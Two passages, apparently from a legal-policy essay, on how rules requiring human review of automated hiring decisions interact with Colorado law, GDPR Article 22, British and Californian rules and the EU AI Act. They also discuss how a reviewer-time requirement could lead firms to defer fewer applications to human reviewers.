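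Proving that a person reviewed a decision can also remove protections for the person affected. In Colorado, an employer that rebuts the presumption no longer owes the applicant the law's disclosure or human review for that decision. The GDPR's Article 22, the British act and California's rules work in a similar way, because enough human involvement takes a decision outside their special protections. If weak proof is enough, applicants lose their own chance to find a mistake because of a review that may have missed it. This supports Green's concern about legitimacy. The AI Act avoids the problem for hiring software, since its duties apply however much people review, but its requirements for reviewers are less specific than Colorado's.

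A rule about reviewers' time could also lead a firm to defer fewer cases. If each review must take ten minutes and the firm won't hire more reviewers, it can comply by deferring 84 applications a day instead of 400. The software would then decide the other 316 alone. In Britain the firm could do this if it offered those applicants the safeguards, but in the EU it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 for each applicant.
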